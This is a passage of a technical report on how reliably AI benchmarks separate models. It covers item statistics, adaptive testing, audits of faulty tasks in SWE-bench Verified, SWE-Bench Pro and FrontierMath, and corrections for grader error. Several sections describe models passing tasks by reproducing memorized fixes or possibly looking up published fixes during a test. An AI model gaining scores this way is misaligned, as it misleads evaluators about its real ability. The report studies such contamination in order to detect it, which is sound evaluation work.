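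These figures depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will disagree with a correct answer key, and the labels may repeat the mistake. Land and Bikel avoided this for GPQA Diamond by treating every key as correct, since the questions require expert knowledge. Subject experts still have to check the flagged items, as the next section describes.

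Ranking items by their item-rest correlation, lowest first, is much simpler and did almost as well. Its precision was 98% in the top 100, the same as the IRT test, and 88% in the top 200. Anyone with the table of answers can compute these correlations in a spreadsheet.

Neither method works for items that every model answers alike. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, or 8%, because every generative model gave the same answer. All the models got most of these right, but when they all give the same answer and the key differs, there may be an error. In *MMGist*, there were 695 items that no model solved, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of them were defective. The other 500 or so may just be hard and could separate future models.

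Qian and colleagues count reversals, where a smaller model solves an item that a larger model of the same family fails. Comparing models within a family avoids having to rank models from different developers. Their 11 models make ten same-family pairs. The benchmark's score is exp(−12 × reversal rate), so 1 means no reversals. SocialIQA scores 0.23 (a reversal rate of about 12%), MMLU-Pro 0.36 (about 9%) and AIME 2024 0.85 (about 1%).

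A low reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean the questions are good. A reversal requires the smaller model to succeed, and small models solve very few AIME problems. Reversals can also happen by luck, even when nothing is wrong with the item. If the smaller model has a 60% chance of solving an item and the larger one has an 80% chance, a single try by each produces a reversal 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2), which is about the rate on SocialIQA.

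### Choosing the most informative questions

Once the item parameters are known, an evaluator can build a shorter test from the items that give the most information about the models being compared. Zhou and colleagues did this and checked the resulting rankings against two public leaderboards based on people's votes between models' answers. The table shows Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

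| Items used | With weak models | Strong models only |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The choice of items makes a big difference among the strong models but little when the weak models are included. The figures in the last column are consistent with seven models, or 21 pairs. If so, the full set of 41,871 items put 13 pairs in the same order as the voters did, and the 1,000 most informative items put 20 in that order. Items chosen for discrimination alone gave the strong models nearly identical scores, because those items' curves are steepest at the ability level that separates weak models from strong ones.

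The result is impressive, but it comes from very few models, and the same models' answers determined which items were chosen. Voters may also prefer an answer for its style, so agreement with them isn't the same as measuring ability correctly.

Testing models on questions that were selected using those same models' results can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 items. On average, each solves 250 items that the other fails. If an evaluator believes that model A is stronger and deletes the 250 items that only B solves as defective, A scores about 67% on the remaining items and B about 33%.

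Qian and colleagues checked for this by holding out three models. Their selection kept 35% of the items, and the held-out models' overall ranks among 14 models changed by one place on average. This is some reassurance, though the held-out models were untuned versions of a family used in the selection. The shorter test spread out these models, but it also raised the best model's average in mathematics from 63.5% to 97.1%, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher there.

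Other short tests aim to reproduce the full benchmark's scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues' *MetaEval* used results from 213 models, a fifth of them held out, and predicted MMLU-Pro scores from about 300 items (2.5% of the benchmark) with an average error of 1.2 points. That is accurate enough for a rough placement, but the best models on a saturated benchmark often differ by less than 1.2 points. Even an accurate copy of the full benchmark's scores can't separate models that the benchmark itself fails to separate.

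### Adapting the test to the model

A fixed selection suits only one level of ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) instead choose items separately for each model, as some computerized exams do for students. They first estimate every item's parameters from other models' results. The new model then answers one item, and a program estimates its ability and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate. This repeats until the model has answered a set number of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same rule for safety tests.

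Hofmann and colleagues estimated the parameters for six benchmarks from 102 models, then tested the method on training checkpoints from six others. They compared it with ordinary accuracy and an IRT ability estimate, both computed from random items. In the table, rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score jumped around from checkpoint to checkpoint. Lower is better for both.

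| | Rank distance, 50 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Fluctuation, 50 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 15.2 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 11.1 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Scoring with IRT produces most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing items adaptively produces most of the reduction in fluctuation. The benefit for ranking is much smaller with 500 items than with 50.

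The method also made a nearly saturated benchmark useful for longer. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stopped rising consistently, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept improving. Adaptive selection also mostly avoided mislabeled items. An adaptively chosen set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.01 known labeling errors on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set. Mislabeled items tend to have low discrimination, and the method rarely selects such items because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination.

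These were checkpoints of open models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method separates frontier models. The method also makes close comparisons harder, because a paired comparison requires both models to answer the same items, although models of similar ability will probably be given many of the same ones.

### Noise in the statistics of single questions

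Item statistics are much less certain than total scores. With 12 models, an item unrelated to ability has about a one-in-six chance of showing a correlation above 0.30, which *EduArt* would class as good. An item whose true correlation is 0.30 has about a one-in-four chance of showing one below 0.10, which *EduArt* would class as poor. With 114 models, fewer than one in a thousand items unrelated to ability would reach 0.30.

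Prediction noise, which Wang found to be the larger part of the noise in most paired comparisons, adds to the problem. It averages out in a total score over hundreds of items, but not in a judgment about a single item. Running each model several times helps, but Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated answers from one model don't replace answers from other models. In their simulations, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error required four times as many models.

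The models also have to differ from one another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated the difficulty of MMLU's 14,042 items using 1,000 open models. When the models were split into two random halves, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of family and size, so each half contained close relatives of the models in the other. Land and Bikel guarded against this by leaving out models whose answers were too similar.

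The item-level data paper tested stability more directly on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items with an expanded set of 122 models. Leaving out any one developer's models barely changed the results, and the average correlation for discrimination was 0.997. Item statistics from a large and varied group of models are therefore quite stable. However, a comparison of frontier models may include only ten relevant models, and their answers alone are too few to give stable statistics.

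IRT gets around this by estimating each item's curve from weaker models and assuming that the curve keeps its shape at higher abilities. Small departures from that shape matter a lot at high abilities. In the worked example, a model at ability 3 had a 98.9% chance of success. If even the strongest models fail 3% of the time, so that *d* is 0.97, the item's information at that ability falls by another factor of almost four.

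Madaan and colleagues objected more broadly in 2024, writing of a "false promise" of item response theory (IRT) for language models. According to Hofmann and colleagues, Madaan's group found that short tests built with IRT could increase the variation between training runs. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed a similar problem for two earlier methods. With one of them, scores from 100 items fluctuated more between checkpoints than accuracy on 100 random items did (30.5 compared with 19.8). Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method reduced this to 6.1. They conclude that the problem comes from giving every model the same short test, and their results support this for models in training.

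The reply doesn't make judgments about single items reliable. Adaptive testing only needs the parameters to be right on average over many items, but the decision to delete an item depends on the estimate for that item alone. Low discrimination is a good reason to check an item before removing it.

### More than one ability

A two-parameter model assigns each AI model a single ability, but a benchmark may test several. Paquin and Jain compared it with a model that has two abilities, one for MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and one for its other subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but the two-ability model still predicted held-out answers better.

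A correlation of 0.965 is high enough to ignore the difference between the two abilities when ranking a wide range of models. But it implies that a model's two abilities typically differ by about 0.26 standard deviations, twice the standard error of 0.13 in the worked example, so which of two close models scores higher can depend on the mix of subjects. Paquin and Jain found that choosing the top 50 models by total MMLU score would miss about 22% of the top 50 for science and mathematics.

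An item can also have high discrimination for a poor reason. In a 1,000-item test of simple deduction, models have to work out which animal a character is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that the items fell into three groups according to which models solved them, and that the groups closely matched the correct answers. One group contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf". The models seem to have differed partly in which animal they tended to name.

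Conversely, a good item can have a low item-rest correlation because it tests a skill that few other items require. Deleting every such item would make the benchmark more uniform and possibly less useful. One remedy is to fit each subject separately, but this leaves fewer items per scale. More complicated statistical models don't always help either. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with several abilities per benchmark, and these did worse than models with one.

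### Questions for stronger models

Items chosen to separate current models will stop doing so as models improve, and some items that don't separate models now may begin to. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately, mostly with results from open models. They estimated zero discrimination for 121 of the 270 items in high school mathematics, compared with five of 193 in high school government and politics. The mathematics items were also among the hardest for these models, nearly all of which had to choose an option without working through the problem first. The same items could separate models that reason before answering.

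IRT can't predict which unsolved items will become useful. If none of the models in the table solved an item, its difficulty could be anywhere above their abilities. Hofmann and colleagues note that all such items effectively get the same maximum difficulty, so an adaptive test soon runs out of ways to distinguish a model that is better than all the earlier ones. They recommend refitting the parameters regularly with new models. Refitting works if some of the unsolved items are sound, so these items are worth keeping once someone has checked their answer keys.

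Items that every model solves may still be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves an easy item reveals its ability on harder ones. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous six months all solved it. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions to these items, including the models' reasoning and tool use. The study then used the results to predict 16 newer models' abilities on the other items.

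A baseline using scores alone had 5.3 times the squared error of these predictions. It was easy to beat because it assumed that each new model was only as good as the average earlier one. Even so, the method failed to beat it in four of ten tests, which covered mathematics and science in different half-years. In early 2025, judges calibrated on older models underestimated the first reasoning models, which solved problems in a new way.

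## Checking for wrong answer keys and broken tasks

Statistics such as the item-rest correlation can flag a suspicious item, but someone still has to read it to find out whether it is faulty. Since 2025, auditors have done this for more than a dozen well-known benchmarks. The share of faulty items ranged from almost none to a third or more. How much faulty items affect a benchmark's ability to separate models depends on how the grader scores answers to them.

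### How defective items shrink a gap

Suppose a share *r* of a benchmark's items is defective. Let *q* be a model's success rate on the sound items and *g* its chance of being marked right on a defective one. Then

observed score = (1 − *r*) × *q* + *r* × *g*

If an answer key is wrong, *g* is near 0 for a model that knows the right answer. If a coding task's tests check almost nothing, *g* is near 1. A model with *q* = 1 scores 1 − *r* + *r* × *g*, which is the ceiling.

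Suppose a benchmark has 731 tasks, the size of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and model A solves 95% of sound tasks while model B solves 90%. If no tasks are defective, the gap in an unpaired comparison is about 3.6 standard errors. If 30% of the tasks are defective and neither model can pass them, the scores become 66.5% and 63%, and the gap is 1.4 standard errors. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, and its standard error nearly doubles, from 1.4 points to 2.5, because the scores are closer to 50%.

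Defective tasks weaken a paired test much less. If both models fail every defective task, the test loses only the disagreements those tasks would have produced if they had been sound. *b* and *c* therefore both fall by 30%, and *z* falls to √0.7, or 84%, of its former value. The table assumes that on 731 sound tasks, A alone would solve 43 and B alone would solve 7.

| 731 tasks | Scores of A and B | Unpaired *z* | Paired *z* |
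|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 95% and 90% | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 30% defective, both models always fail them | 66.5% and 63% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 30% defective, both models always pass them | 96.5% and 93% | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 30% defective, each model passes half of them at random | 81.5% and 78% | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The last row is the worst for a paired test because the models get different results on about 110 defective tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability. Like consistent defects, these inconsistent ones reduce the number of useful tasks, but they also add noise to the comparison.

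### When defects favor one model

As long as *g* is the same for both models, defects shrink the gap but don't change which model is expected to lead. If *g* differs, the gap becomes

(1 − *r*) × (*q*(A) − *q*(B)) + *r* × (*g*(A) − *g*(B))

Suppose B's training data included the original bug fixes, and B memorized a few function names that the faulty tests require. If B passes 15% of the defective tasks in the example and A passes none, B's score rises from 63% to 67.5%. That puts B ahead of A, which stays at 66.5%, even though A is better at every kind of task that isn't defective.

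The weaker model takes the lead when its advantage on defective items exceeds (1 − *r*)/*r* times the stronger model's advantage on sound ones.

| Share of defective items | Advantage in *g* that cancels a 1-point lead in *q* | Advantage in *g* that cancels a 5-point lead in *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 points | 95 points |
| 16% | 5.3 points | 26 points |
| 30% | 2.3 points | 12 points |
| 42% | 1.4 points | 6.9 points |

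If 5% of a benchmark's items are defective, they are unlikely to reverse a clear lead, but at 30%, a modest difference in how two frontier models handle faulty tasks can reverse their order. Adding more items doesn't fix this, because this difference is a bias that doesn't average out.

### Errors in older question sets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues found errors in widely used machine-learning benchmarks and showed that such errors can lead people to choose the weaker of two models (cited in Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*). In 2024, 14 experts rechecked part of MMLU by hand and published the result as MMLU-Redux.

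Vendrow and colleagues wanted what they call platinum benchmarks, tests on which a score of 100% is attainable. They took samples from 15 older benchmarks, gave them to several frontier models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. If only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. An example of a flawed question, from the reading test SQuAD2.0, is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

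| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or relabeled | Average errors per model, before | Average errors per model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

The 27 GSM8K questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction puts the error rate at 5%. Faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks where a before-and-after comparison was possible, but only a tenth on Winograd. A score stuck at 92% can therefore reflect mostly faulty questions on one benchmark and mostly real model errors on another.

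The counts are lower limits, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key. For the same reason, the audit can catch correct answers that the key marks wrong but mostly skips wrong answers that the key marks right, so the cleaned scores may be slightly too high.

Cleaning GSM8K did not make it useful for ranking the best models. Of the 24 models tested on the 274 remaining questions, 16 made between one and six errors, too few for an exact paired test to separate any two of those 16. The cleaned test shows that even strong models of early 2025 still made real mistakes in school arithmetic, which was what Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know.

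### SWE-bench Verified and the figure of 59.4%

SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 audit of the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and whether everything else still works.

In February 2026, the company published a second audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

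- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One bug report asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report. A correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never requested. One original code change fixed three bugs in a SymPy function, but the task describes only the third.
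- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 often failed them, and good models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of all 500. The true share is probably higher, because nobody rechecked the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so they can't be impossible, but some may have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

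If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave less than 3 points of room for improvement instead of 19. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had added it around version 4.1.

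To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the original fix for every task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash output the changed lines of one fix when given only the task's identifier.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. The effect could be large. Thirty-one tasks are 6.2 points, and Liu and colleagues' figures imply that a gap of about 16 tasks is enough for a statistically significant difference between typical neighbors on this leaderboard. A model that remembers the fixes could therefore get a significant lead without being better at fixing bugs. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench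 Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro above its supposed ceiling

The recommendation lasted about five months. In July 2026, the company withdrew it in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered those 286:

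- AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied common failures several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score was already 80.3%, which *Welcome to June 10, 2026* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Innermost Loop, attributes to Claude Fable 5. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass 34% of the broken tasks, or 58% if it solved only 90% of the sound ones.

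Part of the explanation is that "broken" covers both overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, which can lower scores, and low-coverage tests, which can raise them by letting incomplete solutions pass.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, tasks whose main fault is low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Ceiling if models fail all broken tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
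| Ceiling if models pass those with low-coverage tests | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other broken tasks a model must pass to reach 80.3% | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Lax tests can't explain the whole excess. Even if the model solved every sound task and passed every one with lax tests, it must also have passed dozens of tasks with strict tests or poor descriptions.

Some of those passes may be legitimate. An overly strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all of them, and a model that follows the project's naming habits may choose the name the test requires. Calling a task "broken" means that failing it is weak evidence about the model's ability. The task may still be solvable, so the 70% was not a true ceiling.

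Contamination could explain others. When OpenAI probed SWE-Bench Pro for contamination in February, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But newer models, including Fable 5, have come out since then.

A model that can search the web or the project's later history could also find the published fix during the test. OpenAI's audit contains no direct evidence of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a similar case in mathematics, in which a model solved a problem with the help of an old preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

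Someone with the models' transcripts could tell why a model passed a broken task. If the tests were lax, the solution will be incomplete. If the model remembered the fix, its solution may contain names or details that nothing in the task suggests. If it looked the fix up, the transcript will show the search. Without this check, the comparison between models is doubtful even if the total scores look reasonable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports SWE-Bench Pro scores of 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, a gap of about 42 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, Claude's pass rate on those tasks would only need to be 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's to produce the entire gap.

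### FrontierMath before and after its repair

FrontierMath gives the best evidence on how repairing a benchmark affects scores, because its makers fixed it and retested models. It is a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. According to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, they found errors in about one problem in 20 when they reviewed a random subsample again.

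That estimate was much too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had reviewed the problems, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. That is 147 of the original 350, or 42%. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, which may be why human reviewers missed so many errors.

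Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the old version come from Epoch AI, and its scores on the new version come from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Problems with errors in v1 | Score on v1 | Score on v2 | v1 score expected if *g* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
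| Tiers 1–3 | 43% | 50% | 82.5% | 47% |
| Tier 4 | 38% | 38% | 58.5% | 36% |

The last column multiplies the v2 score by the share of sound problems in v1. The result is within 3 points of the actual v1 score in both cases, so the simple formula accounts for nearly the whole increase. The remainder corresponds to a *g* of about 5%. This assumes that the repaired problems are about as hard as those that were always sound, and that nothing else about the test changed.

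A low *g* also helps explain why the rankings held. If nearly every model fails nearly every faulty problem, no model can gain much of an unfair advantage from them. But Epoch AI's description of the rankings as "similar" allows for some models swapping places, and with 42% of problems faulty, a difference of 1.4 points in *g* cancels a 1-point lead on the valid problems. Among the six models for which OpenAI lists v1 scores, GPT-5.4 Pro was third on Tiers 1–3 and second on Tier 4. On v2 in mid-June, it was fourth of 29 on Tiers 1–3 and fifth of 30 on Tier 4, with at least one newer model, Fable 5, ahead of it. These positions fit Epoch AI's description, but they can't confirm that models with close scores kept their order.

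The repair changed how well the benchmark separates models, even where their order stayed the same. On the new Tier 4, Fable 5 solves 36 of 41 problems (88%) and GPT-5.4 Pro solves 24 (58.5%), a gap of 3.2 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. On the old version, which had 48 problems, the formula predicts scores of about 56% and 38%. That gap would be only 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant.

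The errors had also made the benchmark look further from saturation than it was. Only 57% of the v1 problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound, so the highest achievable score was somewhere around 57% to 60%. The best v1 score on those tiers in OpenAI's list is 52.4%, which left about 5 to 8 points of headroom instead of the apparent 48.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had given an earlier hint of this. It pooled many runs of many models and found that the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated that even endless reruns of those models would stay below 70%. At the time, the unsolved problems seemed too hard for the models. The close match between 57% solved and 57% sound is partly a coincidence, since models got some faulty problems right and hadn't yet solved all the sound ones. Still, if the pooled result of many models stops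 rising well below 100%, the unsolved items are worth checking for errors.

Epoch AI could also check for contamination, because it withholds part of FrontierMath from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to much of it. Epoch AI holds back the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and all of the material for 20 of the 48 in Tier 4. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the held-back ones in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-back ones. Epoch AI found neither difference significant, but that is only modest reassurance, because with 53 held-back problems the difference in Tiers 1–3 had to exceed about 15 points to be significant.

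### Choosing which items to review

An audit needs a random sample to estimate how many items are defective, and a targeted sample to find as many defective items as possible. The 59.4% figure is easy to misread because it comes from a targeted sample, so it doesn't estimate the share of defective items in the whole benchmark.

Reviewing a random sample of 100 items is enough for a rough estimate of a benchmark's defect rate. If reviewers find five defective items, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate across the whole benchmark is 2% to 11%. If they find 30, it is 22% to 40%. This shows whether a full audit is worthwhile, though it won't identify most of the defective items.

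To get both, an auditor can divide the benchmark into groups, review a different share of each, and weight the results by group size:

*r* = sum over groups of (group's share of the benchmark) × (defect rate found in the group)

In SWE-bench Verified, the 138 often-failed tasks make up 27.6% of the benchmark. Their defect rate of 59.4% adds 0.276 × 59.4%, or 16.4 percentage points, to the overall defect rate. The defect rate of the other 362 tasks is unknown. If auditors checked a random 60 of them and found three defective, the estimated rate for that group would be 5%. This would add 0.724 × 5%, or 3.6 points, for an overall estimate of 20%.

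If the reviewers found no defects, the defect rate could still be above zero. When *m* randomly chosen items contain no defects, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 3/*m*. For 60 items that is 5%, so the total would be between 16% and 20%, not counting the reviewers' own mistakes.

The same check would improve the SWE-Bench Pro estimate. The filter cut the engineers' work from 3,655 individual reviews to 1,430, but OpenAI describes no review of the 445 tasks that passed the filter. If 5% of those were broken, the estimate would rise by 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

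An audit should also include items that models usually pass, because tests that accept wrong answers turn up there. An audit of failures alone will find mainly answer keys that reject correct answers, and fixing those will mainly raise scores.

### Reviewing the items

Reviewers should form their own opinion of an item before they see anyone else's. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro read the task, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis and models' attempts. For a question with a short answer, a reviewer can go further and solve it without seeing the key.

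It helps to record the type of fault as well as its presence, because tests that are too strict lower *g* and tests that are too lax raise it. Labeling both "broken" obscures this difference, as the confusion over the 70% ceiling shows. Reviewers also shouldn't know which models pass the item, because they may be more willing to delete items that a favored model fails.

AI systems can do much of the searching for errors. They flagged about a third of FrontierMath when earlier human checks had suggested 5%, and the final count after human review was even higher. But different models can make the same mistake, and people make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with those of MMLU-Redux on 100 shared questions and found one difference, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. It makes sense to have models flag items, and to have people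 confirm each change and read a random sample of the unflagged items.

Even several reviewers per item can miss faults. Three engineers approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 of the tasks were faulty. For its later audit, OpenAI had a record of 64 attempts by a strong model, which the first reviewers lacked. Reviewers can use failed attempts to find the exact test that rejected a reasonable solution.

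### Measuring agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers disagree about which items are broken, the estimated defect rate depends on whom you ask. Simple percentage agreement can look good by chance, particularly when most items get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

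In the two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, agents found 200 of 286 tasks broken and engineers found 249. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, which suggests that their 249 include all 200 found by the agents. If so, the two reviews agreed on 237 tasks (83%), calling 200 broken and 37 not broken. They would have agreed on 65% by chance, because both called most of the tasks broken. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.5, which is only moderate agreement.

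The 74% overlap that OpenAI reports is for the categories of fault that the agents assigned. The engineers and the agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Because low-coverage tests inflate scores, this disagreement makes an estimate of the true ceiling less certain.

Two independent reviews can also indicate how many defects both have missed. If one finds *n*₁ defective items, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* items are on both lists, the total is roughly

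*n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose two teams review the same 500 items and find 40 and 50 defects, 30 of them in common. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67. The teams have found 60 different defects between them, so about seven remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones. The formula doesn't work for the two SWE-Bench Pro reviews, since both looked only at tasks that the same filter had flagged.

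### Rescoring after corrections

Corrected scores can be compared only if the evaluator applies the corrections to every model. If the answer key or the grading program was wrong, regrading the old answers is enough. If the question was wrong, the models have to answer the corrected version.

FrontierMath needed both regrading and a corrected problem in January 2026, months before the large audit. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults in two of the 48 problems. The first had a faulty grader, and regrading gave credit to five entries, all versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The second had an error in its problem statement, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore gained up to two problems, or 4.2 percentage points, while models from other developers gained nothing.

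For the second problem, Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This saved money and probably made little difference, because a weak model is unlikely to solve a research-level problem. But it meant that a model that had scored 8%, for example, could not gain the point.

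## Checking whether the grader is accurate enough

Correcting a benchmark's questions and answer keys doesn't guarantee correct scores, because the grader can still reject right answers or accept wrong ones.

Exact matching takes little compute and is consistent, but it may reject "1/2" when the key is "0.5". Unit tests accept any code that behaves correctly in the cases they cover. Many open-ended questions have no single right answer. For these, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes using a language model as the judge, either to pick the better of two answers or to score a single answer. Picking between two answers is better for detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. People can also grade answers, as on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

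### How grading errors shrink a gap

Let *S* be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and *T* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model answers a share *q* of the items correctly, then

observed score = *S* × *q* + (1 − *T*) × (1 − *q*) = (*S* + *T* − 1) × *q* + (1 − *T*)

If *S* and *T* are the same for two models, the last term cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

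observed gap = (*S* + *T* − 1) × true gap

The factor *S* + *T* − 1 is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of whether the answer is correct.

Suppose *S* is 0.80 and *T* is 0.95, so *J* is 0.75. If model A answers 90% of the items correctly and model B 85%, their observed scores are 72.5% and 68.75%, which shrinks the 5-point gap to 3.75 points. A model with no wrong answers would score 80%, so the benchmark would appear to have 20 points of headroom that don't exist.

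The gap also becomes harder to detect because the observed scores are closer to 50%. With 1,000 items, the true gap would be 3.4 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, but the observed gap is 1.8. Making up for the grader's errors would take about 3.4 times as many items.

### Correcting the scores

If *S* and *T* are known, it is easy to reverse the formula:

corrected score = (observed score + *T* − 1) ÷ (*S* + *T* − 1)

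For model A, this gives (0.725 − 0.05)/0.75, or 90%. In practice, evaluators have to estimate *S* and *T* from a sample of answers that people have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty of those estimates in the variance of the corrected score:

variance ≈ (*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *q*)² × *T*(1 − *T*)/*m*₀ + *q*² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁) ÷ (*S* + *T* − 1)²

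Here *p* is the observed score, *n* the number of items, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-marked sample. With 100 of each, model A's corrected score has a standard error of 5.2 points, compared with 0.9 for a perfect grader. Most of that error comes from estimating *S*, so it helps to mark more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the sample gives about 168 right answers and 32 wrong ones here, which lowers the standard error to 4.2 points.

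The next table shows what correction does to the gap between A and B. The human-marked samples contain 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| 1,000 items, unpaired | Expected gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 5.0 points | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Uncorrected scores | 3.75 points | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Corrected, *S* and *T* known exactly | 5.0 points | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Corrected, one sample for both models | 5.0 points | 2.7 | 1.8 |
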